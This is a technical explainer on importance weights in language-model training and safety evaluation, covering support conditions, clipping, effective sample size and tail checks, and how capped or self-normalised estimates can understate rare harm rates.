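# Bias from clipped and self-normalised importance weights in language-model alignment penalties and safety evaluations

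## What importance weights do and where language models need them

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. It weights each sample by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Owen's 2018 lecture on the method, *Monte Carlo*, lists insurance failures and electrical blackouts among the rare events that call for it. Its main uses with language models are in training, where a model often learns from text that a slightly different model wrote, and in safety evaluation, where researchers may want to know how often one model behaves harmfully but have replies only from another.

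Importance weights can be very large, and a single large weight can dominate an average. Practitioners therefore cap the weights, drop samples with extreme weights, or divide by the sum of the weights. Each remedy changes what the average estimates, which is important when it is used as a harm rate or as a penalty meant to constrain a model.

Three models are involved. The current model, π, is the one being trained or evaluated. The sampling model, μ, produced the responses; it may be an older version of the current model, a copy running in different software, or another model. The reference model stays fixed, and a penalty discourages the current model from drifting away from it. Samples are off-policy when they come from a model other than the current one ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions, and here an action is the next piece of text).

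### The identity and its condition

Fix a prompt, let y be a response to it, and let f(y) be any number that depends on the response: a reward, say, or 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The importance weight is w(y) = π(y)/μ(y). Then, summing over all responses,

average of f under π = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · f(y) = average of w·f under μ.

The only step is to multiply and divide by μ(y). In practice, one averages w·f over n responses drawn from μ. This plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the average of f under π.

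Suppose every reply to some prompt is either harmful or harmless, and the probability of a harmful reply is 0.00001 under the sampling model and 0.001 under the current model. A harmful reply then has weight 0.001/0.00001 = 100, and a harmless one has weight 0.999/0.99999, or about 0.999. If f is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, the average of w·f under the sampling model is 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001, which equals the current model's harm rate, in line with the identity.

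The derivation divides by μ(y), so it breaks where μ(y) is zero. The sampling model must therefore be able to produce whatever the current model can produce. Owen notes that this condition is strictly needed only where f is not zero, but requiring it wherever π is positive is safe for any f. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) shows that the bias when the condition fails is minus the sum of π(y)·f(y) over every output the sampling model cannot produce. This bias can only lower an estimated harm rate. If the sampling model in the example could not produce the harmful reply, the estimate would be zero for any number of samples.

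Sampling from a language model can easily violate the condition, because few people sample from the model's exact distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable next tokens (the words or word fragments in which a model writes), and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both methods give every other token probability zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's open model, warns that this mismatch "violates the principles of importance sampling" and destabilises training. DeepSeek's engineers record which tokens the sampler excluded and exclude the same ones from the current model during training. This restores the condition, but it changes π itself to a truncated model.

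No weight on the tokens that survive truncation can correct for the tokens it removes. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows that the exact weight of every surviving token is the share of probability that the truncation kept, which averaged 0.99 in the paper's runs. Weights so close to 1 would not normally suggest a problem. Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model under two rules for over-long answers, one leaving them out of the update and the other counting them as failures. With exact sampling, the choice of rule barely affected the model's entropy (the spread of its next-token probabilities). With truncated sampling, the two rules pushed entropy in opposite directions, and applying the exact token weights left 98% of the difference. Wang and colleagues also surveyed technical reports and public training recipes.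 Of the 55 that disclose their training sampler, 7 use a truncation or temperature setting that the training side does not correct for.

### Weights multiply along a response

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The same holds for μ, and the weight of the whole response is therefore the product of the token weights:

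w(y) = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T, for a response of T tokens.

A sequence's importance weight is the product of its per-token probability ratios, so small differences between two models on each token can produce a very large or very small weight over a long passage. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, documentation for an open-source training library, works out a case in which the current model gives each token 1.1 times the probability that the sampling model gave it. The weight is about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. With a ratio of 0.9 per token, the weight would fall to about 0.00003 after 100 tokens.

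Many training systems avoid the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that token weights and whole-response weights are unbiased for different quantities.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the current model from the reference model is the average, over the current model's own responses, of the log of a probability ratio:

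KL(π‖π_ref) = average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, although the log-ratio of a single response can be negative. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, because the log turns products into sums.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is itself trained on people's preferences between responses. The usual objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty: a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference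 Regularization in RLHF* (2026) adds that the penalty is also meant to preserve what the reference model has already learned.

How well the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward is disputed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that if the reward is wrong, maximising it within a small distance of the reference model is still maximising the wrong thing, and points to large training runs that did well with no KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* likewise reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. A fixed rule can check answers in those domains, so the model has fewer errors in the reward to exploit.

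The two-outcome example also shows a limit of KL divergence. If the sampling model is also the reference model, the harm rate has risen a hundredfold, yet the KL divergence is 0.001 × log 100 + 0.999 × log 0.999, or about 0.0036 in natural logarithms. The divergence is small because a rare reply contributes little to an average log-ratio, however bad it is.

The penalty is defined as an average under π, so estimating it from off-policy samples requires importance weights. For this reason, *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies its per-token KL formula (one of several in use) by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy.

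### Where off-policy samples come from

Training can create a need for importance weights even when nobody intends it. Generating text is slow, so engineers produce a large batch of responses, split it into smaller ones and update the model on each in turn. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an earlier version of the model than the one being trained. Asynchronous systems also let the sampler keep using old parameters while training continues.

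The second cause is that training uses one program, such as vLLM, to generate text quickly and another, such as FSDP, to compute the updates. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the two can assign significantly different probabilities to the same tokens even with identical model parameters. Differences in numerical precision are one reason, and running the generator in 8-bit arithmetic to save time widens the gap.

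Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two causes exactly. They compute one extra probability for each token, using the sampler's old parameters in the training software. The log of the token's weight then splits into two terms:

- policy lag: the log-probability under the new parameters minus that under the old ones, both in the training software;
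- numerical discrepancy: the log-probability in the training software minus that in the generating software, both with the old parameters.

The lag grows as training proceeds, while the discrepancy stays roughly constant, and either can harm training. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on the number puzzle Countdown, starting from 8.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 46.5% when the model trained on its own fresh samples. Without correction, it reached 26.4% with an 8-bit sampler and fell to 0.2% with a sampler that kept its initial parameters throughout. The usual correction, importance weighting with a cap, recovered much of the loss with the 8-bit sampler and some of it with the fixed sampler. These were short runs of a small model, chosen to make the effect measurable.

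Other sources are more deliberate, such as the demonstrations and responses pooled from several models that Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) mention in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*.

The remaining source is evaluation, where the use of another model's outputs is deliberate. A developer may use logs from last year's model to estimate how a new one would have behaved on the same prompts, which reinforcement-learning researchers call off-policy evaluation. An evaluator may also build a model specifically to sample from. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight the outputs to estimate the original model's harm rate.

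### Three operations called clipping

Much confusion in this literature comes from the word "clipping", which can refer to any of three operations that act on different ratios and change them in different ways.

Capping, also called truncation, replaces a weight w with the smaller of w and a limit c. It is unrelated to the truncated sampling of top-k and top-p. A sample whose weight exceeds c stays in the average with weight c, whereas masking drops any sample whose weight lies outside a set range. Li's documentation gives typical limits of 1.5 to 5 for token weights and 2 to 10 for whole responses, so a weight of 100 would be capped or its sample dropped. For a harm rate, capping can only lower the expected estimate, by an amount that depends on c.

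The PPO clip is part of the training algorithm proximal policy optimization and its descendant GRPO, and it affects the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model. Let A be the advantage of a response, which is how much better it scored than a baseline such as the average for its prompt. The algorithm maximises the smaller of w·A and w′·A, where w is the token's weight, w′ is that weight forced into the range from 1−ε to 1+ε, and ε is typically 0.2. If A is positive, the gradient raises the token's probability but vanishes once w exceeds 1.2. If A is negative, the gradient lowers the probability but vanishes once w drops below 0.8.

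So the rule stops movement that has already gone far enough in the favoured direction, but it does not cap the weights in general. Suppose the harmful reply in the example were a single token with a negative score A. Its weight of 100 is far above 1.2, but because A is negative, the smaller of the two terms is the unclipped 100·A, and the token contributes to the update with its full weight. A cap of 10 would have cut that contribution to a tenth.

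Log-ratio clipping is part of the KL penalty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) defines it as limiting log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to the range from −τ to τ before averaging, so that a few extreme responses cannot dominate the penalty. This ratio divides by the reference model's probability, whereas an importance weight divides by the sampling model's probability. A response just sampled from the current model can therefore have its log-ratio clipped even though its importance weight is exactly 1.

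A single training run can use all three kinds of clipping. The loss that Li sets out combines two of them through an intermediate model, which is the current model as it stood at the start of the update round. A capped weight corrects from the sampling model to this intermediate model, and the PPO clip then limits how far the current model moves away from it. Adding a KL penalty with a clipped log-ratio would introduce the third.

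### A rare harm in 10,000 samples

None of this clipping would be necessary if unbiasedness were enough. The two-outcome example shows why it isn't.

If an evaluator draws 10,000 replies from the sampling model, the expected number of harmful ones is 0.1. The probability of seeing none is 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 90%, and the plain estimate of the current model's harm rate is then zero. About 9% of the time there is exactly one harmful reply, and the estimate is 100/10,000 = 0.01, ten times the true rate of 0.001. Two or more turn up in roughly one batch in 200. The estimate is always a multiple of 0.01, so it can never equal the true rate. It is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates offset the zeros on average, but an evaluator who runs the test once will most likely get an estimate of zero.

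If the sampling model could never produce the harmful reply, the estimate would be zero in every batch. An evaluator who sees a zero in one batch can't tell whether the support condition fails or the sampling model produces the reply too rarely for it to appear.

More samples reduce the error, but slowly. By a calculation in Owen, estimating the probability p of an event with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p samples. Sampling the current model directly, with its harm rate of 0.001, would take 100,000. Sampling from μ, with its harm rate of 0.00001, takes about ten million, because every harmful reply has the same weight and the relative error depends only on how many appear in the sample. If the two harm rates were swapped, the difficulty would disappear, since 10,000 samples from μ would contain about ten harmful replies, each with a weight of only 0.01. Angell and colleagues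 engineer this arrangement with their unsafe versions.

Very low harm rates are worth estimating. Angell and colleagues note that at a million queries a day, a harm rate of one in a million still means one harmful output a day on average. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with safety training, 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it returned its single most likely answer, but 74% drew at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

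The lopsidedness also makes comparisons unreliable. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that choosing between two policies by importance sampling can pick the worse one more often than not. This happens in the example if the current model is compared with a rival whose harm rate is known to be 0.0002. The current model's harm rate is five times as high, but it looks safer in nine batches out of ten because its estimated rate is zero.

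## Checking whether the weights are heavy-tailed

An evaluator who gets a harm rate of zero from 10,000 weighted replies needs some way to tell whether the model is safe or the sample happened to miss the harmful replies. Statisticians use several measures to judge whether a few rare, very large weights could dominate the average. These measures are all calculated from the weights of the sampled replies, so they take almost no extra computation, but they cannot account for a large weight on a reply that wasn't sampled.

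### The mean weight and the second moment

The weights should average about 1, since setting f = 1 in the importance-sampling identity gives Σ π(y) = 1. If the sampling model can't produce some of the current model's responses, the expected weight falls short of 1 by the total probability the current model gives those responses. A batch mean well below 1 suggests either that the sampling model can't produce some responses or that the weights are heavy-tailed and the batch contains too few of the rare, large ones. It can also mean that the recorded probabilities are wrong.

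The second moment is the average of w². Since the mean is 1, subtracting 1 from the second moment gives the variance of the weights, which is also called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence of the current model from the sampling model:

χ²(π‖μ) = Σ μ(y) · w(y)² − 1.

The χ² divergence is zero when the two models are identical. A large weight raises it far more than it raises a KL divergence, which uses only the logarithm of the weight. In the two-outcome example, the harmful reply has a weight of 100 and adds 0.00001 × 100² = 0.1 to the second moment. The second moment is then 1.098, and subtracting 1 gives a χ² of 0.098.

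### What a batch is worth

Effective sample size turns the spread of the weights into a number of samples. The usual formula, which the statistician Augustine Kong proposed in 1992, is

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size is n when all n weights are equal and about 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. Many programs report it as a fraction of n. As the batch grows, that fraction approaches 1/(1 + χ²), which is 91% in the example.

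The name "effective sample size" is partly justified. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, cite a bound by which the variance of the plain weighted average is at most the largest possible value of f² divided by the effective sample size, provided the effective sample size is calculated from the exact χ² and not estimated from the batch. For a harm rate, f is at most 1. The 10,000 replies in the example have an effective sample size of about 9,100, so the standard error is at most 0.0105. That bound would be useful for a harm rate of 0.3, but it is about ten times the rate of 0.001 that the evaluator is trying to measure.

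### The shape of the tail

The k̂ statistic ("k-hat") describes how quickly the largest weights thin out. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the M largest of n weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, or 300 for a batch of 10,000. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tails of data. Of the weights above the threshold u where the tail begins, the share that exceeds u by more than x is then

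(1 + k·x/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ sets the scale, k sets the shape, and k̂ is the fitted value of k. For positive k, only moments of order below 1/k are finite. The variance is therefore finite if k is below 0.5, and the mean if k is below 1.

When k is between 0.5 and 1, the plain average still converges, but its error shrinks only like n^(k−1) for n samples. Halving the error then takes about ten times as many samples at k = 0.7 and about a thousand times as many at k = 0.9, instead of the usual four. Vehtari and colleagues warn against relying on an estimate when k̂ exceeds 0.7, or 1 − 1/log₁₀ n if that is lower. The limit is 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for anything above about 2,000. An earlier version of their paper (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) used 0.7 at every sample size.

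Pareto smoothing uses the same fit to adjust the largest weights. It replaces the M largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The z-th smallest of them becomes the quantile at (z − ½)/M or the largest raw weight, whichever is lower. This spreads out the top weights, whereas capping would set them all to the same value. In simulations with exponential distributions, the smoothed estimate had a smaller typical error than the raw one in every case. Smoothing only adjusts weights that the batch contains, so the batch must still include weights from the tail.

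A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so if the sampling model can produce them all, there is a largest weight and the variance is finite. But Vehtari and colleagues point out that the largest weight can be so high that the estimate behaves at any practical sample size as though the variance were infinite. They recommend k̂ for such cases too.

### How many samples importance sampling needs

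Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, asked how many samples a weighted average needs before it is close to the truth. Let L be the KL divergence of the current model from the sampling model (not from the reference model, as in the training penalty). They proved that, under a condition on the weights, roughly exp(L) samples are both necessary and sufficient. If n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error is at most

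√(average of f² under π) × [e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2)],

where P is the probability under the current model. If n = exp(L − t) instead, with t large enough, some function f will probably come out wrong. The function they use to show this is f = 1, for which the estimate is just the mean weight and the right answer is 1.

This requires log w, over the current model's responses, to stay close to its average L. Both bounds become small only when t exceeds the typical fluctuation of log w, so "roughly exp(L)" can cover a wide range. One of the paper's examples can be read as two toy language models that each write 100 tokens from a two-word vocabulary. The sampling model picks the first word 50% of the time, and the current model picks it 70% of the time. L is then 8.2 and exp(L) is about 3,700, but log w has a standard deviation of 3.9. Lowering or raising the exponent by one standard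 deviation changes the figure to about 80 or 180,000.

The second moment in this example is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million, which suggests a far larger sample. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives the general inequality, exp(L) ≤ 1 + χ², and notes that the gap between the two sides can be arbitrarily large. χ² governs the mean squared error, which a huge error in one batch out of a million can dominate, while exp(L) governs the typical error. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses χ² as the measure when the second moment is finite and exp(L) when it is infinite.

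An evaluator measuring a harm rate of 0.001 needs a small relative error, since an absolute error of 0.001 would be as large as the rate itself. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that for rare events like this, L must be the divergence of the current model's *harmful* responses alone from the sampling model. In the two-outcome example, the current model has only one harmful reply, which the sampling model produces with probability 0.00001. L is therefore log 100,000, and the required sample is on the order of 100,000, even before setting a precision target. Using the ordinary divergence of 0.0036 would give a required sample of exp(0.0036), or about one.

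*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rough threshold with an exact condition. Let p be the current model's harm rate. As the problem gets harder and the sample size n grows, the ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if w/(p·n) shrinks to zero on the current model's harmful responses. In the example with 10,000 replies, w/(p·n) is 100/(0.001 × 10,000) = 10, which is far from zero. With ten million replies it would be 0.01.

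### Growth with length

The second moment also shows how fast whole-response weights deteriorate with length. Suppose each token's weight has a χ² of 0.01, and so a second moment of 1.01, independently of the other tokens. The second moments multiply along the response:

second moment of w(y) = 1.01^T, for a response of T tokens.

After 100 tokens, 10,000 responses give an effective sample size of about 3,700, smaller by a factor of 2.7. After 1,000 tokens the factor is about 21,000, and the effective sample size is less than 0.5.

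No program will print that last figure, because the formula for effective sample size can't return less than 1. If the logs of the weights are roughly normal, a batch of 10,000 would typically give an effective sample size of a few dozen. The weights that make the true second moment so large are too rare to appear in most batches, so the computed value is too high in the worst cases.

The Chatterjee–Diaconis count is lower at this length but also grows exponentially. For two models that differ slightly, KL divergence is about half of χ², so each token adds about 0.005 and 1,000 tokens add 5. The count is then exp(5), or about 150. But log w has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and adding one standard deviation to the exponent raises the count to around 3,500. At 4,000 tokens, an ordinary length for a reasoning model, the divergence is 20 and the count is exp(20), or nearly 500 million.

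### A batch that passes every check

A clean result is not a guarantee, mainly because the sample may have missed the tail. An evaluator with 10,000 replies would compute the following in the two-outcome example, first from the usual batch with no harmful reply and then from the occasional batch with one.

| | No harmful reply | One harmful reply | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 0.999 | 1.009 | 1 |
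| Standard deviation of weights | 0 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Effective sample size | 100% | 51% | 91% |
| Estimated harm rate | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

When a batch contains no harmful replies, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100%, although the batch provides no information about the harm rate. The 300 largest weights are identical, so there is also no tail from which to estimate k̂. The one batch in eleven that does contain a harmful reply looks worse on nearly every measure. An evaluator who discarded batches with an effective sample size below 60% would discard every batch containing a harmful reply and always report a harm rate of zero.

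A better estimate of the effective sample size would not help much, because even the exact value is 91%, which looks safe. The formula uses only the weights and ignores f, the quantity being averaged. The error in an estimated harm rate depends on the spread of w·f, whose second moment is 0.1. Dividing this by the square of the harm rate gives 100,000, so in relative terms 10,000 replies are equivalent to a tenth of one sample.

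The mean weight in the first column falls short of 1 by about 0.001, which is almost exactly the probability of the missing harmful reply. With real models, variation in the weights of harmless responses hides this shortfall. If those weights have a standard deviation of even 0.3, the mean of 10,000 weights varies by about 0.003 from batch to batch, three times the shortfall. The mean weight is useful for detecting a missing tail that holds much of the current model's probability, but a rare harm by definition holds little.

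Chatterjee and Diaconis constructed a case of that more detectable kind, in which a check they had proposed fails. The check is whether the largest weight's expected share of the total is small, say below 1%. In their counterexample, every weight is ½ except at one point out of N, where it is (N + 1)/2. Until the sample includes that point, the largest share is tiny and the effective sample size is 100%, yet the average is wrong. Checking the mean weight would reveal the problem here, because it stays at ½ when it should be near 1.

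Checks that do take f into account have a different problem when no reply in the batch is harmful. Vehtari and colleagues give a version of effective sample size for a particular f, and a version of k̂ fitted to the tail of w·f. With no harmful replies, f is zero throughout, so the effective sample size becomes zero divided by zero and k̂ has no data to fit. An evaluator would at least notice these failures. The 2015 version of their paper avoids the zeros by fitting the tail of w·√(1 + f²) instead. When f is 0 or 1, this only multiplies the weights of harmful replies by 1.41, so a batch with no harmful replies gives the ordinary k̂.

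The estimated standard error is more likely to mislead, since it is also zero in such a batch and looks like perfect precision. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of models, at which the estimated variance has probably dropped below the tolerance whether or not the average has converged. The sample size in the proof is around 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is an objection in principle. Their simulation with the two-word models above is more worrying in practice, because the estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size from one to a million, and comparing it with the actual error showed that it was misleading.

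The evaluator could have spotted the problem by counting the harmful replies. Beh and colleagues show that the expected number of rare events in the sample must grow without limit for the estimate to converge. If it stays near some number c, the estimate is zero with probability about e^(−c). In the example c is 0.1, which accounts for the 90% of batches that give an estimate of zero. When the count is zero, the weights have had nothing to correct, and the evaluator cannot infer the current model's harm rate from it.

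### What training libraries log

Training software now prints many of these figures at every step. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, the practical guide to the verl library, lists the mean, spread and extremes of the weights, their effective sample size, and χ² for tokens and for whole responses. Its sample code raises a warning under any of these conditions:

- a mean weight below 0.5 or above 2;
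- an effective sample size below 30%;
- a standard deviation of the weights above 1;
- a token-level χ² above 1;
- an estimated KL divergence above 0.1 in absolute value.

If the harmful reply were a single token, both batches in the table would pass all five tests on their uncapped weights, though the second would pass only narrowly. The limits are also too loose for weighting whole responses. A token-level χ² of 0.01, a hundredth of the warning level, is enough to make the weights of 1,000-token responses unusable.

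The logged KL divergence can't be used in the Chatterjee–Diaconis formula, because it is KL(μ‖π) and the formula needs KL(π‖μ). The logged value averages log(μ/π) over the sampling model's responses, so responses that are likely only under the current model contribute little to the average.

The same name can also refer to different quantities. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, the corresponding page for the Swift library, also lists a whole-response χ² as "chi2_seq". Li computes it from the product of the token weights, while Swift uses their geometric mean, which keeps the figure on the same scale as the token-level one and so removes the growth with length. For 1,000 tokens with a χ² of 0.01 each, the expected value of Li's figure is about 21,000. Swift's is about −0.01, so it can't be a χ² divergence, which is never negative. Neither library lists k̂ among its metrics.

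### Effective sample size as a control

P3O, a method from Fakoor and colleagues, uses the effective sample size to limit each update, so nobody has to choose a clip range in advance. It computes the effective sample size as a fraction from the token weights in each batch. That fraction caps every token's weight, and 1 minus the fraction sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the sampling model. When all the weights are 1, the update is the same as GRPO's. As the weights spread out, the cap falls and the penalty gets stronger.

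They compared P3O with GRPO on mathematics problems, running each configuration once. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's final training reward was 0.196, 0.467 or 0.514 depending on the clip range, and P3O reached 0.510 without tuning. The difference was clearest with an eight-billion-parameter model and an 8-bit sampler. Both methods peaked at step 16, with rewards of about 0.55. GRPO's reward was below 0.1 from step 27, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 until the plotted run ended at step 35. Between steps 15 and 30, the GRPO model's accuracy on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics contest, fell from 50% to 3%, while the P3O model's rose from 48% to 53%.

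These results are evidence for P3O as a whole, and weaker evidence for effective sample size as such. Fakoor and colleagues did not run CISPO, which caps the weights at a fixed value, so the 8-bit test can't show whether the benefit came from using an adaptive cap or from having any cap. The nearest comparison is a run with an asynchronous sampler, in which GRPO's update happened to reduce to a fixed cap of 5. GRPO led in the middle of that run, but P3O finished ahead by 0.607 to 0.510.

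In another test, they changed the sampler's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, but the software recorded each token's probability before applying the temperature. The weights were therefore wrong, and the effective sample size could not reflect the change. At a temperature of 1.2 only GRPO collapsed, and at 0.6 both methods did.

Fakoor and colleagues compute the effective sample size by averaging over tokens, so response length alone doesn't lower it. They note that halving every weight leaves it unchanged, and that splitting the same responses into different small batches can change both its value and the resulting update. They also warn that a finite batch "can miss rare tokens with large ratios", which makes its effective sample size much too high, so they don't treat a high value as evidence that the two models are close.

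## Capping or masking the weights

Capping the weights at a limit c makes the estimate vary less from batch to batch, but it also makes the estimate converge to the wrong value. An exact formula gives the error and, for a harm rate, shows whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### What a cap removes

The capped estimate is the average of min(w, c)·f over the samples. Every weight w is the sum of min(w, c) and an excess (w − c)₊, which equals w − c when w is above c and zero otherwise. Averaging both parts under the sampling model gives

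average of min(w, c)·f under μ = average of f under π − Σ μ(y) · (w(y) − c)₊ · f(y).

The last sum is the amount lost to capping. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) derives this result in the same way. Only responses with weights above c contribute to the sum. If f is never negative, as with a harm rate, no term is negative, so any bias in the estimate is downward. If f can take either sign, as an advantage does in training, the bias can be in either direction.

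The sample size does not appear in the formula, so more data does not reduce the bias at a fixed cap. In the two-outcome example, where the harmful reply has a weight of 100, a cap of 10 gives an expected estimate of 0.00001 × 10 = 0.0001, which is 0.0009 below the true value of 0.001. Even with ten billion replies, an evaluator would get almost exactly 0.0001. A cap of 2 lowers the expected estimate to 0.00002.

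Any cap below 100 applies to all the harmful replies, so the expected estimate is the cap times the sampling model's harm rate and doesn't depend on how often the current model produces such replies. With a cap of 10, the expected estimate would still be 0.0001 if the current model's harm rate were 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Capping lowers the variance of the evaluator's estimate. Ionides shows that the variance of the capped estimate is at most c/n times the average of f² under π. With 10,000 replies, a cap of 10 cuts the standard error in the example from 0.0032 to 0.00032. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, falls from 0.00001 to about 0.0000009.

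An evaluator who always reported a harm rate of zero would get nearly as large an improvement, with a mean squared error of 0.000001. The cap that minimises the mean squared error here is about 9, and its expected estimate is one eleventh of the true rate. Mean squared error is therefore a poor criterion for rare harms, because estimates close to zero score well on it. Ionides also cautions that it is not a perfect criterion, and gives the pricing of financial options as a case where bias matters.

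### Letting the cap grow with the sample

Ionides's rule sets the cap to the square root of the sample size, c = √n. As n grows, the cap rises past any given weight, and the bias goes to zero as long as the average of |f| under π is finite. The variance bound becomes the average of f² under π divided by √n, which also goes to zero. The estimate therefore converges to the true value even if the weights have infinite variance. Any cap that grows without limit but more slowly than n also gives convergence.

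The case for a square-root cap depends on the tail of the weights. Ionides assumes a power-law tail with shape k, the quantity that k̂ estimates. If k is below 0.5, the square-root cap keeps the usual error rate of 1/√n and slightly improves on the uncapped average. If k is between 0.5 and 1, the best cap grows like n^k, which is faster than √n. Heavier tails call for a *higher* cap because more of the average lies in the part that a cap removes. In the worst case the theory covers, halving the error at k = 0.7 takes about ten times as many samples with the best cap and about 25 times as many with the square-root cap.

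Growing the cap too slowly is also risky. Ionides tested several growth rates on two bell curves, with the sampling curve narrower than the target. With a cap of n^0.25, the bias eventually outweighed the reduction in variance. A cap of n^0.75 reduced the variance too little, while √n came close to the best cap that someone who knew the true answer could have chosen.

In the two-outcome example, the rule sets the cap at exactly 100 for 10,000 replies. This equals the largest weight, so the cap doesn't reduce any weight, and the estimate is again unbiased and zero in 90% of batches. The rule prevents a permanent bias, but it cannot correct for harmful replies that are missing from the sample.

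Ionides also proves that with a square-root cap and a bounded f, the estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, but around the capped average rather than the true one. By the same tail calculation, the bias can shrink more slowly than the standard error when k is above 0.5. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the capped estimate could then miss the true average more often as the sample grows.

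Another option is to choose the cap from the data. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) caps the product w·f instead of w. A cap of zero always gives an estimate of zero, and an infinite cap gives the raw average. The paper proposes a way to use the data to choose between these extremes, with guarantees for finite samples. Ionides's own method estimates the bias by averaging the amounts that the cap removed, combines this with an estimate of the variance, and picks the cap with the lowest estimated mean squared error.

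Ionides's method works badly when harms are rare. If a batch of 10,000 contains one harmful reply, the estimated squared bias is zero for every cap, because the method subtracts a noise correction that cancels it exactly. That leaves only the variance term, c²/n², which is smallest at a cap of zero, so the estimated harm rate is also zero. With two harmful replies, the method sets a cap of about 50, which has the same effect as ignoring one of them. Ionides acknowledges that capping makes the most difference when the raw estimate is unreliable, which is also when the bias is hardest to estimate.

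### Bounding the shortfall

An evaluator can limit the possible bias without estimating it. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1. Replacing f by 1 in the formula for the shortfall can only increase it, so

shortfall ≤ Σ μ(y) · (w(y) − c)₊ = 1 − (mean capped weight),

because the uncapped weights average 1. The true value lies between the capped estimate and the capped estimate plus this gap. The bound holds even if the sampling model cannot produce some responses, since their probability under π is also missing from the mean capped weight.

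Bottou, Peters and colleagues introduced this argument for online advertising in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2013). They set weights above the limit to zero, which is masking, although they call it clipping. The argument works the same way for both.

In the example, a cap of 10 gives a mean capped weight of 0.0001 + 0.999 = 0.9991, which is 0.0009 below 1, so the harm rate must lie between 0.0001 and 0.001. The upper limit is exactly right because only the harmful reply loses weight. It also equals 1 minus the capped estimate of the *harmless* rate. Capping can only lower the two estimates, so the capped harm rate is a lower limit on harm, and the capped harmless rate gives an upper limit.

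These figures are expected values, but an evaluator has to estimate the mean capped weight from the same batch. Sampling noise hides the shortfall when the standard error of that mean is larger than the shortfall, as in the earlier case of harmless weights with a standard deviation of 0.3. In that case, an evaluator who allowed two standard errors for noise would typically get an upper limit of about 0.007, seven times the true rate. Reducing the standard error to half the shortfall would take about 440,000 replies.

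The gap becomes a problem with long responses. For the earlier 1,000-token responses, with a χ² of 0.01 per token and roughly normal log-weights, a cap of 10 gives a mean capped weight of about 0.30. A model that always behaved harmfully would get an estimated harm rate of about 30%, and the bound would allow for a shortfall of up to 70 percentage points.

Bottou and colleagues use two intervals to tell these problems apart. The outer interval covers sampling noise, and if it is wide, the evaluator needs more data of the same kind. The inner interval covers the gap, and if it is wide, the evaluator needs data from a different sampling distribution.

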